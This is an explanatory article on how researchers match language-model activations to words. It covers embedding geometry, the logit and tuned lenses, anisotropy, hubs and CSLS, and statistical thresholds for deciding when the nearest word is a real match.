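# Matching machine representations to human words and concepts in embedding spaces

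## Words and activations as points in a space

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It does this by arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually several thousand long. The numbers in a vector can be read as a position, much as latitude and longitude give a place on a map, so researchers picture a model's vectors as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the embedding space. Some of those points represent known words, but most of the vectors that a model computes while it runs do not match any word exactly. Researchers often interpret such a vector by finding the word whose vector is closest to it.

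Matching vectors to words is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. How much the closest word reveals about a vector depends on how the vector was produced and on what kind of object a concept is in the space.

### From a text to a prediction

Meta released the model Llama 2-7B in 2023, and researchers still use it for studies of this kind. When it is given the unfinished text "She sat on the bank of the", a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama 2's list has about 32,000 entries, and each of the seven words here is common enough to be a single token.

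For each token on the list, the model stores a vector called the token embedding. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), each vector in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the full table of embeddings holds about 131 million. The vector for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers. A layer has two parts, and each part adds something to the vector at every position in the text. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. The second, a feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position by itself. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ (leaving the other positions implicit), the step is

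$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each $h_\ell$ is an activation, the vector at one layer and one position. With seven tokens and 32 layers, this text has 224 activations. Since every step is an addition, the activation for "bank" at layer 20 equals the token embedding of "bank" plus what the first 20 layers added. Some of that probably comes from "sat on", which suits a riverbank better than a lender, but none of it can come from "of the", because attention in these models can't use later tokens.

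The model predicts the next token from the final activation $h$ at the last position. It holds a second table, the unembedding matrix, with a vector $u_i$ for every token $i$. The score of token $i$ is the dot product $u_i^\top h$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its score, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it. Here "river" should have one of the highest scores. All 32,000 tokens receive a score, as they would if $h$ were replaced by any other vector with the same number of entries.

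The equation above leaves out normalisation, which the model applies to the activation before each attention part, each MLP and the unembedding matrix. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) relies on the property that $\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, so stretching a vector stretches the divisor by the same factor and leaves the output unchanged. The next computation therefore receives the direction of an activation without its length. Guda (2026) tested 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* and found that behaviour followed direction, not length.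 Length still matters indirectly, because the same addition from a layer turns a long activation less than a short one.

Many analyses treat LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, which simplifies the arithmetic but can make the results quite wrong. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used this shortcut on GPT-2 Small to estimate how much each attention head (one of the parallel units inside the attention part) contributed to the score of the correct token. On average, the estimates were off by about half the size of the true effect. The error disappeared after they fine-tuned the model to run without LayerNorm, and its predictions got only slightly worse. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this holds for larger models.

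### Tokens, words and concepts

In the example, each word was one token, but a tokenizer can also split a word into several. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these tokens corresponds to north or east. The tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens when it is capitalized and four when it is not.

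Models rebuild words that span several tokens mostly in their early and middle layers, but they don't always succeed. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that 23 percent of these words never became decodable from the activations over their last token. Busigin and Pinter split whole words in two to study the rebuilding. Llama 2-7B predicted much the same continuations for "ad" and "vanced" as for the whole word "advanced", including "technology". When the word was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

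The word "bank" is a single token that can stand for two concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, so the lender and the side of a river are separate concepts. The definition doesn't require that people have a name for a concept. Both meanings of "bank" share the same token embedding, and only the activations in later layers can differ.

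Other concepts take a phrase to express. The meaning of "break a leg" doesn't follow from "break" and "leg", and the same is true of a name like "Neil Young". Feucht and colleagues suspect that models handle such phrases as single units. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover nearby tokens from an activation. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes became unable to recover the tokens reliably within the first few layers, which did not happen at other tokens. The result is suggestive, but a method they based on it for listing a model's units recovered less than 2 percent of the multi-token words in their documents.

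A search among token embeddings therefore cannot return "northeastern" or "break a leg", because neither has its own embedding, and it cannot distinguish the two meanings of "bank", because they share one.

### Points, directions and regions

Two vectors are near each other when the distance between their points is small, or when the angle between the arrows from the origin to those points is small. Training tends to put tokens with similar uses close together, so nearness is worth measuring. This doesn't imply that a concept is a point, and there are at least two other candidates for what it could be.

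One way to represent a concept is as a direction in the space. In older word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", a finding that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) traces to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. In this picture, gender is a step that can start from many points, rather than a fixed location.

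*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) stresses that "direction" can mean either a vector added to an activation to put a concept in or a vector multiplied with an activation to read the concept off. These two vectors can differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example with the concepts "cat" and "happy". The vectors that represent them overlap, but both concepts remain perfectly readable because the reading vector for "cat" is at a right angle to the vector that represents "happy", and vice versa.

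A concept might also correspond to a region of the space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted up to 32,000 overlapping clouds to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations at a time. Each cloud had a centre and ten directions of internal variation. Some clouds were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose internal directions tracked the contexts in which the token appeared. Others were broad, such as one for movies with the genres spread out inside it, and emotions took several neighbouring clouds. With many clouds, Gemma's were mostly narrow and tied to particular tokens, while Llama's stayed mostly thematic, so nearness between activations does not seem to mean the same thing in every model.

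Shafran and colleagues had to treat centres and directions differently when steering a model with these clouds. A centre $\mu$ is a point in the space, so they moved an activation $x$ part of the way towards it, using $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu$. To steer along a direction inside the cloud, they added that direction to $x$.

Matching an activation to its nearest word works best if concepts are points. If concepts are directions, an activation is a sum of many of them, and a single word names at most one. If concepts are regions, a distance means little unless we know how wide the region is, because a distance that stays well inside the region for "movies" could reach far outside the one for "National".

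### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions in embedding space, which researchers call features. Under this hypothesis, adding a feature to an activation shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto the feature measures how strongly the concept is present. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give the example of "Paris" as a sum of features for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball.

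The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, and the weak form covers only some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for models of this type. Days of the week are a standard counterexample because they lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions, and Yao and colleagues note that no single direction is enough to represent them. Probes and experiments that steer models along single directions provide plenty of support for the weak form. Mackey and colleagues separated activations from three mid-sized models into a roughly linear part and a curved part. Most of what their chosen lens could read was in the linear part, except on tasks with a known curved structure. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis "a useful approximation", which seems about right.

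Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features must overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, projecting their sum onto feature 1 gives $1 + \cos 72^\circ = 1.31$ instead of the correct value of 1. When only feature 2 is active, the projection onto feature 1 is still 0.31, so a concept can seem present in an activation that doesn't contain it. When features 1 and 3 are active, the projection is 0.19 because they are 144 degrees apart.

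The overlaps can be much smaller in thousands of dimensions than in two. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store $m$ features and read each one with a fixed vector, provided that no more than $k$ are active at once. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the dimensions that this construction needs.

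So there is room for superposition, and small artificial networks do exhibit it. According to Barez and colleagues, it is still a hypothesis that large language models do too. The usual sign of superposition is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can have other causes. For example, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if a set of perpendicular features is rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to several features even though none of them overlap. Sparse autoencoders can also extract interpretable features from activations without superposition, so finding such features doesn't show that superposition is present.

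### Three claims about a match

Someone who labels a vector with a word could be claiming any of the following:

1. The vector has a nearest word.
2. The vector is close to that word.
3. The word says what the vector does in the model.

Every vector has a closest token, because any finite list of scores has a highest one. Suppose we compare a vector of 4,096 random numbers with Llama 2's token embeddings, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. The highest cosine will typically be no more than about 0.065, so even the closest token will be at an angle of at least about 86 degrees. That token also cannot describe what the vector does in a model, because no model computed the vector.

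Real vectors can also have uninformative neighbours. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models that turn each patch of an image into a vector in a language model's embedding space. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five tokens nearest to a vector fitted the picture. At least one did for 32 percent of the vectors when the comparison was with token embeddings, and for 24 percent when it was with the unembedding matrix.

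Even a close and sensible match doesn't establish the third claim, that the model uses the vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, class reading a vector through the vocabulary as correlational evidence, since a component with a high score may not be necessary for the output. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well. Establishing use requires an intervention, in which one changes the vector and observes the effect on the model's behaviour.

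Interventions also reveal vectors that help a model build a word without being close to that word's embedding. Busigin and Pinter ran Llama 2-7B on split words such as "po" plus "or", which the model successfully rebuilds as "poor", and "err" plus "or", which it largely fails to rebuild as "error". They copied the output of three early attention heads from the successful run into the failed one. Across thousands of such pairs, the late activation in the failed run initially had a similarity of about 0.43 to the successful run's word, compared with 0.95 in a successful rebuild. Copying the heads' output closed 39 percent of that gap. The vectors that these heads write had an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding of the word they were helping to build, so any threshold strict enough to reject the random vector's best match would also have rejected these vectors.

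## Finding the nearest word and deciding whether it is close enough

To label an activation with a word, a researcher needs a reference set, which is a collection of vectors with known labels. A model's token embeddings are one such set, and the vectors in its unembedding matrix are another. Krojer and colleagues point out that the common methods all follow the same three steps. For an activation $h$ and reference vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

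1. Compute a score $s_j = f(h, r_j)$ for every reference vector.
2. Keep the $k$ vectors with the highest scores (often five).
3. Return their labels.

A method of this kind is called a lens. Lenses differ in their reference set, the function $f$, and whether they transform $h$ first, and any of these choices can change the answer. The three steps always return a match, so leaving some vectors unlabelled requires a separate rule.

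### Distance, cosine and inner product

Euclidean distance, $\|h - r\|$, is the length of the straight line between $h$ and $r$, and a smaller value means a closer match. A model scores its tokens with the inner product (or dot product), $h^\top r$. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, giving $h^\top r / (\|h\|\,\|r\|)$, so it depends only on the angle between them.

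Take an activation $h = (2, 1)$ and a vocabulary of three words. Each measure picks a different one:

| Word | Distance from $h$ | Cosine with $h$ | Inner product with $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1.6, 1.4) | **0.57** | 0.97 | 4.6 |
| B = (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | **1.00** | 2.5 |
| C = (4, 0) | 2.24 | 0.89 | **8.0** |

A is the closest point to $h$. B is half as long as $h$ but points in the same direction. C is at the widest angle to $h$ and has the highest inner product only because it is so long.

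Euclidean distance and the dot product are related by the identity $\|h-r\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|r\|^2 - 2h^\top r$. If all the reference vectors have the same length, only the last term differs between candidates, so Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine similarity give the same ranking. In real models the lengths vary, so the choice of measure can change the ranking.

Doubling $h$ to (4, 2) shows a problem with distance. The cosines stay the same and the inner products all double, so B still ranks first by cosine and C by inner product. But the nearest point is now C, at a distance of 2.00, with A at 2.47. Because of normalisation, the model's next computation would be the same for both versions of $h$, so a label based on distance can change even when that computation does not. Most lenses use cosine or the inner product.

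Cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict preferences from the inner products. Under one common training objective, only these products affect the result. One can therefore multiply a coordinate of every user vector by a nonzero number and divide the same coordinate of every item vector by it without changing the predictions, but the cosines will change.

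In the three-word example, multiplying the second coordinate of $h$ by 4 and dividing the second coordinate of each word by 4 leaves the inner products at 4.6, 2.5 and 8, but A now has the highest cosine (0.63). Doing the reverse gives C the highest cosine (0.99). Any of the three words can therefore be the nearest by cosine, depending on which of three equivalent systems is used.

Steck and colleagues found an extreme case in which a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the cosines between items looked very different under different rescalings. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, but they didn't test any. The proof also doesn't apply to a second training objective, which penalises the length of the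 two sets of vectors separately, as weight decay does in larger networks. That objective has a unique solution (up to rotations, which don't affect cosines), though nobody has shown that its cosines are the best guide to meaning.

There is at least one way to rescale a language model's activations and token vectors without changing any token's score. The last normalisation step multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight, and one can move these weights into the unembedding matrix. Doing so can change the cosine between an activation and a token's vector but not their inner product, which is a reason to prefer the inner product for comparisons with the unembedding matrix.

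### The embedding lens and the logit lens

The embedding lens lists the tokens whose embeddings are closest to an activation by cosine similarity. The name comes from work on models that read images. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested it on photographs with human-labelled objects, counting how often an object's label was among the five tokens nearest to one of the image vectors. In early and middle layers, the embedding lens found the label more often than the logit lens, its main alternative.

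The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*. It uses the unembedding matrix and the inner product, and it works as follows:

1. Take the activation $h_\ell$ after some layer $\ell$.
2. Skip all the remaining layers and apply the model's final normalisation to $h_\ell$.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token.
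4. Convert the scores into probabilities, if needed, and list the highest.

The final activation is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

nostalgebraist tried this on the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. In the early layers the top token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a word of the right general type. After "an aut", a middle layer's best guess was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was "million" before the model settled on a comma. The right answer was "billion". In most cases the model's final choice was already near the top of the list by the middle layers.

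Comparing a model's intermediate activations with its unembedding matrix won't necessarily give meaningful results. A model could rotate its activations at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the comparison meaningless. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, so the coordinate system tends to carry over, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

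The two lenses measure different things. In "She sat on the bank of the", an embedding lens applied to an early activation over "bank" would probably return "bank" or something similar. A logit lens applied to a late activation there would return guesses for the next word, such as "of". Neither result is wrong, but only the first is about what "bank" means. nostalgebraist also cautioned that activations probably contain other information, which scores over tokens can't show.

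### What the tuned lens corrected

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed to find plausible predictions in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, the top token was often the one the model had just read.

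The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over many texts, once with the lens and once with the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would be equal. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their test.

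They identified two causes. Later layers may add something that isn't zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. The coordinate system also drifts from layer to layer. The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the activations as possibly "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

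$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the missing average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. To train them, one freezes the model, runs it on ordinary unlabelled text, and adjusts both until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. The trained lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model tested. A translator trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, which supports the idea of gradual drift.

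The tuned lens is better for predicting a model's output. It is less clear that it is better for finding out what an activation represents, because it is trained to match the final output. If an activation represents something that has no effect on the next token, the lens is not trained to reveal it. Belrose and colleagues did check that the lens relies on much the same directions as the model. Erasing the directions that most affected the lens also tended to change the model's output a lot. Other lenses keep the activation as it is and change the reference set. LatentLens, for example, compares activations with words in context.

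### Anisotropy and centring

In the middle layers of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine of 0.6, so a score of 0.6 there is not evidence of a good match. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that this average rises to nearly 1 in the last layer. The activations occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions, a property known as anisotropy.

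Anisotropy can reverse the meaning of a similarity score. Suppose that the activations for "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model represents "dog" in nearly the same way everywhere, but if they average 0.99, two uses of "dog" are on average less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore measured the average cosine between random words in each layer and subtracted it from the score.

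*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures each layer's anisotropy by the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and by the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. The two measures are closely related, since a large component shared by all the vectors is enough to make both high. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine over all pairs is the square of the length of their average, so a random-pair cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.77.

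The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average vector before computing cosines. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The original cosine was high because the vectors share a large first component, even though their second components are opposite.

Reference sets need centring too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that GPT-2's unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean. If the vectors have similar lengths, two random tokens have a cosine of about 0.27. The paper recommends centring the vectors before normalising their lengths, because normalising uncentred vectors nearly eliminated a correlation that centring preserved. Centring the reference set doesn't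 change the logit lens ranking, though, because it changes every token's inner product with $h$ by the same amount.

Sometimes the shared component is in a few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls these "rogue dimensions" and shows that they can dominate the cosine between any two tokens. In models built on Llama 2-7B, Fan and colleagues identify one group of image vectors by checking whether either of two particular coordinates is more than 20 times the root mean square of all 4,096. Such a coordinate makes up at least $20^2/4096$, or about 10 percent, of the vector's squared length, so it adds at least about 0.1 to the cosine between any two vectors in which it is this large and has the same sign.

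A cosine is a sum of one product per coordinate, so it is easy to check which coordinates produce a high score. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) first rewrite the embeddings using axes that are as statistically independent as possible. These axes tend to have recognisable meanings. The researchers then work out how large a product would be by chance, to identify which shared meanings contribute significantly to a match.

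### Hubs and how to correct for them

Even after centring, some words, called hubs, come up as the nearest match for far too many vectors. Hubs arise because in a space with many dimensions, most points are far from each other and at similar distances from the average of the data. A point slightly closer to the average than the rest is then slightly closer to almost every other point, though not especially close to any of them.

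Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a vector as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared tokens with each other by Euclidean distance, the top hubs were mostly junk: line breaks combined with long runs of spaces in Pythia, tokens such as "madeupword0000" in OPT, and word fragments such as "remn" and "glimp" in OLMo. If an activation's nearest word is one of these, we learn very little about the activation from the match.

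The models' own predictions also have hubs, but Nielsen and colleagues argue that these are harmless. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of 50,000 texts. These hubs were frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often the right guess. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 28 percent for other tokens. So if the logit lens often returns "the" in the last layer, this probably just reflects what the model predicts. This argument is weaker for earlier layers, where the logit lens can strongly favour particular tokens.

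The best-known correction for hubs comes from machine translation. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, mapped the word vectors of one language into the space of another and took the nearest word as the translation. To keep hubs from winning too often, they introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. Applied to activations and words, it is

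$$\mathrm{CSLS}(h, r) = 2\cos(h, r) - \rho(h) - \rho(r).$$

Here $\rho(h)$ is the average cosine between $h$ and its $K$ nearest words, and $\rho(r)$ is the average cosine between the word $r$ and its $K$ nearest activations. A hub is a word close to many activations, so its $\rho(r)$ is high and its score is reduced more.

For example, suppose an activation has a cosine of 0.50 with a junk token and 0.45 with "river", and $\rho(h)$ is 0.40. If the junk token's average is 0.48 and that of "river" is 0.30, the junk token scores $1.00 - 0.40 - 0.48 = 0.12$ and "river" scores $0.90 - 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.20$. "River" is now the best match. $\rho(h)$ is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect this ranking, but it makes scores more comparable between activations.

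CSLS raised translation accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points in all twelve directions that Conneau and colleagues tested using a mapping learned from a small dictionary. From English to French, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 81.1 percent. The results were nearly identical for $K$ of 5, 10 and 50, and *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) still uses 10 as standard practice. With activations, $\rho(r)$ depends on which activations are in the sample. If the sample came from texts about rivers, "river" would become a hub and CSLS would penalise it.

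### How good a match can luck produce?

Even after these corrections, a meaningless vector still has a nearest word. Fan and colleagues found two groups of image vectors that were almost the same for every picture, with cosines above 0.95 between images. The embedding lens labelled one group "igh" and the other "jav". Removing both groups changed the model's average test score from 52.7 to 52.8. The labels helped the researchers track the groups from layer to layer, but they didn't describe anything.

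To rule out such matches, we first need to know how high the best score would be for a vector unrelated to any word. This is a short calculation in a perfectly even space, where a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Take a fixed direction as the first axis, and let $v$ be a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The cosine between them is $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and each has the same average, so the average of $v_1^2$ is $1/d$. Since the distribution of $v_1$ is symmetric around 0, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

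With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a word's vector has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156. Its distribution is close to normal, and the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. For 50,000 words this is 4.65 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.073. A more exact calculation gives 0.066, so a random vector's best match will have a cosine of about 0.07.

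The number of dimensions matters more than the number of words. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 50,000 words would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. The number of searches also matters a little. If someone labels 1,000 random vectors and reports the best match overall, its similarity will be around 0.09.

The threshold can be much lower when the word to check is known in advance, as it was for Busigin and Pinter. The average cosine of 0.053 they measured for their attention heads would not stand out in a search through the whole vocabulary. But for a single word in an even space, a cosine that large is more than three standard deviations above zero, before any averaging over cases.

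These figures are only a lower limit, because vectors in real embedding spaces are not spread evenly across directions. This unevenness, called anisotropy, raises cosine similarities overall. The vectors may also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which widens the distribution of similarities. With 100 effective dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the best of 50,000 random matches has a similarity of about 0.4.

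The baseline therefore has to be measured on the same model and layer. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found that in most of the text-embedding models it examined, cosines between vocabulary items roughly followed a normal curve with a nonzero average. If activations behave similarly, the best of 50,000 unrelated words should score about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. With an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of, say, 0.05, that would be a cosine of 0.81. Subtracting the average for random pairs, as Ethayarajh did, isn't enough when the score is the best of a large number, because it should be compared with other best scores.

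### When everything is about equally far away

Euclidean distance has a related problem. As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest points often end up at almost the same distance. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved that this happens when the spread of the distances becomes small relative to their average. For any small $\varepsilon$, the probability that the farthest point is within $1+\varepsilon$ times the distance of the nearest one then approaches 1.

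When coordinates are independent, the distances from a query to other points become more similar, relative to their size, as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, so it grows in proportion to $d$, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For 50,000 points whose 4,096 coordinates all follow a standard normal distribution, the nearest point to a typical query is about 87 away and the farthest about 94. In three dimensions, the farthest point would be dozens of times as far away as the nearest. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest.

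The effect doesn't require independent coordinates, and Beyer and colleagues saw it with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. They noted that a nearest neighbour is still meaningful if the query nearly coincides with one of the points, if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, or if the points vary along only a few directions. Word vectors could well be an exception, because related words cluster.

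Nielsen and colleagues compared the unembedding vectors of different tokens in five language models and found that the distances were concentrated in Pythia and OPT but extended down to zero in Llama, Mistral and OLMo. All five models had junk hubs, so the absence of concentration doesn't guarantee sensible neighbours.

### Rules for rejecting a match

Suppose an activation's best match is "river", with a cosine of 0.31, and the next is "rivers", with 0.30. Only 1 percent of unrelated vectors have a best match above 0.28. "River" would count as a match under a rule that requires a cosine above 0.28, but not under one that requires a clear lead over the second-best word.

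A fixed cut-off rejects the nearest word if its cosine similarity is below a set value, such as 0.4. Fixed cut-offs are simple and easy to reproduce, but they don't carry over between models. In a 4,096-dimensional space whose vectors are spread evenly in all directions, two random vectors would practically never have a cosine as high as 0.4, but in the middle layers of GPT-2, random pairs of words average well above that.

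A percentile rule would accept the match, because 0.31 is above the 99th percentile of the best scores for unrelated vectors (the null distribution). An advantage of this rule is its known error rate, since about 100 of every 10,000 meaningless vectors will pass. Choosing the unrelated vectors is difficult. Vectors of random numbers set the threshold too low because they lack the component that real activations share, and real activations may be truly related to some of the words they match. Random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as the activations seem a reasonable compromise.

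Cases in which the right answer is "no match" also help. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes words that have no counterpart in another language, along with ordinary words, and computes the CSLS score of each one's nearest word in the other language. It treats the score as a matter of degree. One could calibrate a threshold for activations in a similar way, given activations known to represent something without a word.

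A rule based on the gap between the two best matches would reject "river", because its score of 0.31 is too close to the 0.30 for "rivers". That seems wrong, since the two words mean nearly the same thing. Vocabularies contain many such pairs, including plurals and capitalised versions. Beyer and colleagues offer a better rule. They call a search unstable if most points are within $1+\varepsilon$ times the distance of the nearest one. Under this rule, "rivers" doesn't count against "river", because the best match only has to stand out from most of the vocabulary. When a query falls in a cluster, they recommend returning the whole cluster.

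Conneau and colleagues used another rule to build their dictionaries, keeping a pair of words only if each was the other's nearest neighbour. This made the dictionaries much smaller but more accurate. The rule would be too strict for most activations, since thousands of them may reasonably match the same word.

A person or another model can ignore the scores and judge whether the label makes sense. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the labels of image patches and compared its verdicts with people's in 1,020 cases. The agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave GPT-5 single words because full sentences sometimes interfered with its judgments.

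Judges can be too generous. In that study, only one of five words had to be suitable, and a word could count if it fitted something elsewhere in the image. If an unrelated word had a 5 percent chance of seeming to fit, at least one of five would seem to fit 23 percent of the time. A judge's verdicts therefore need a baseline too, which one can get by mixing in randomly drawn labels. Judging also requires knowing what the vector is supposed to represent, which is easy for a patch of a photograph but much harder for an activation in the middle of a text.

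The percentile rule seems the best default for deciding whether a vector is close enough to a word, and a judge can then check whether the word makes sense.

### How a cut-off sets the number of concepts

Studies of image-recognition networks ran into the threshold problem years ago. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to know how many units in such networks detect something that people have a word for. They collected images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared this area $M$ with the area $L$ that people had marked for a concept:

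$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

The score, called intersection over union, is 0 if the areas don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples shown reached only about 0.3. The criticism has some force, because if the two areas are equally large, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8 percent of the unit's area lies on the concept. But two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5 percent of the images would score only about 0.0025, so 0.04 is far above chance. The cut-off also excludes large concepts. Since $M$ covers just 0.5 percent of the images, a concept that covers more than about 12.5 percent can't reach 0.04 even if the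 unit responds to nothing else.

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a different threshold would have produced a different number of detectors. They found that the ranking of the networks stayed the same, and they used the counts only for comparisons. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the same threshold to networks that read chest X-rays and makes the same point. A count such as "80 concepts" would mean little unless the threshold were reported with it.

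Human raters provided a partial check on the labels. Among units whose interpretation people had already agreed on, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last of the five layers tested, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37 percent, partly because the list of concepts had few good words for the simple patterns those units detect.

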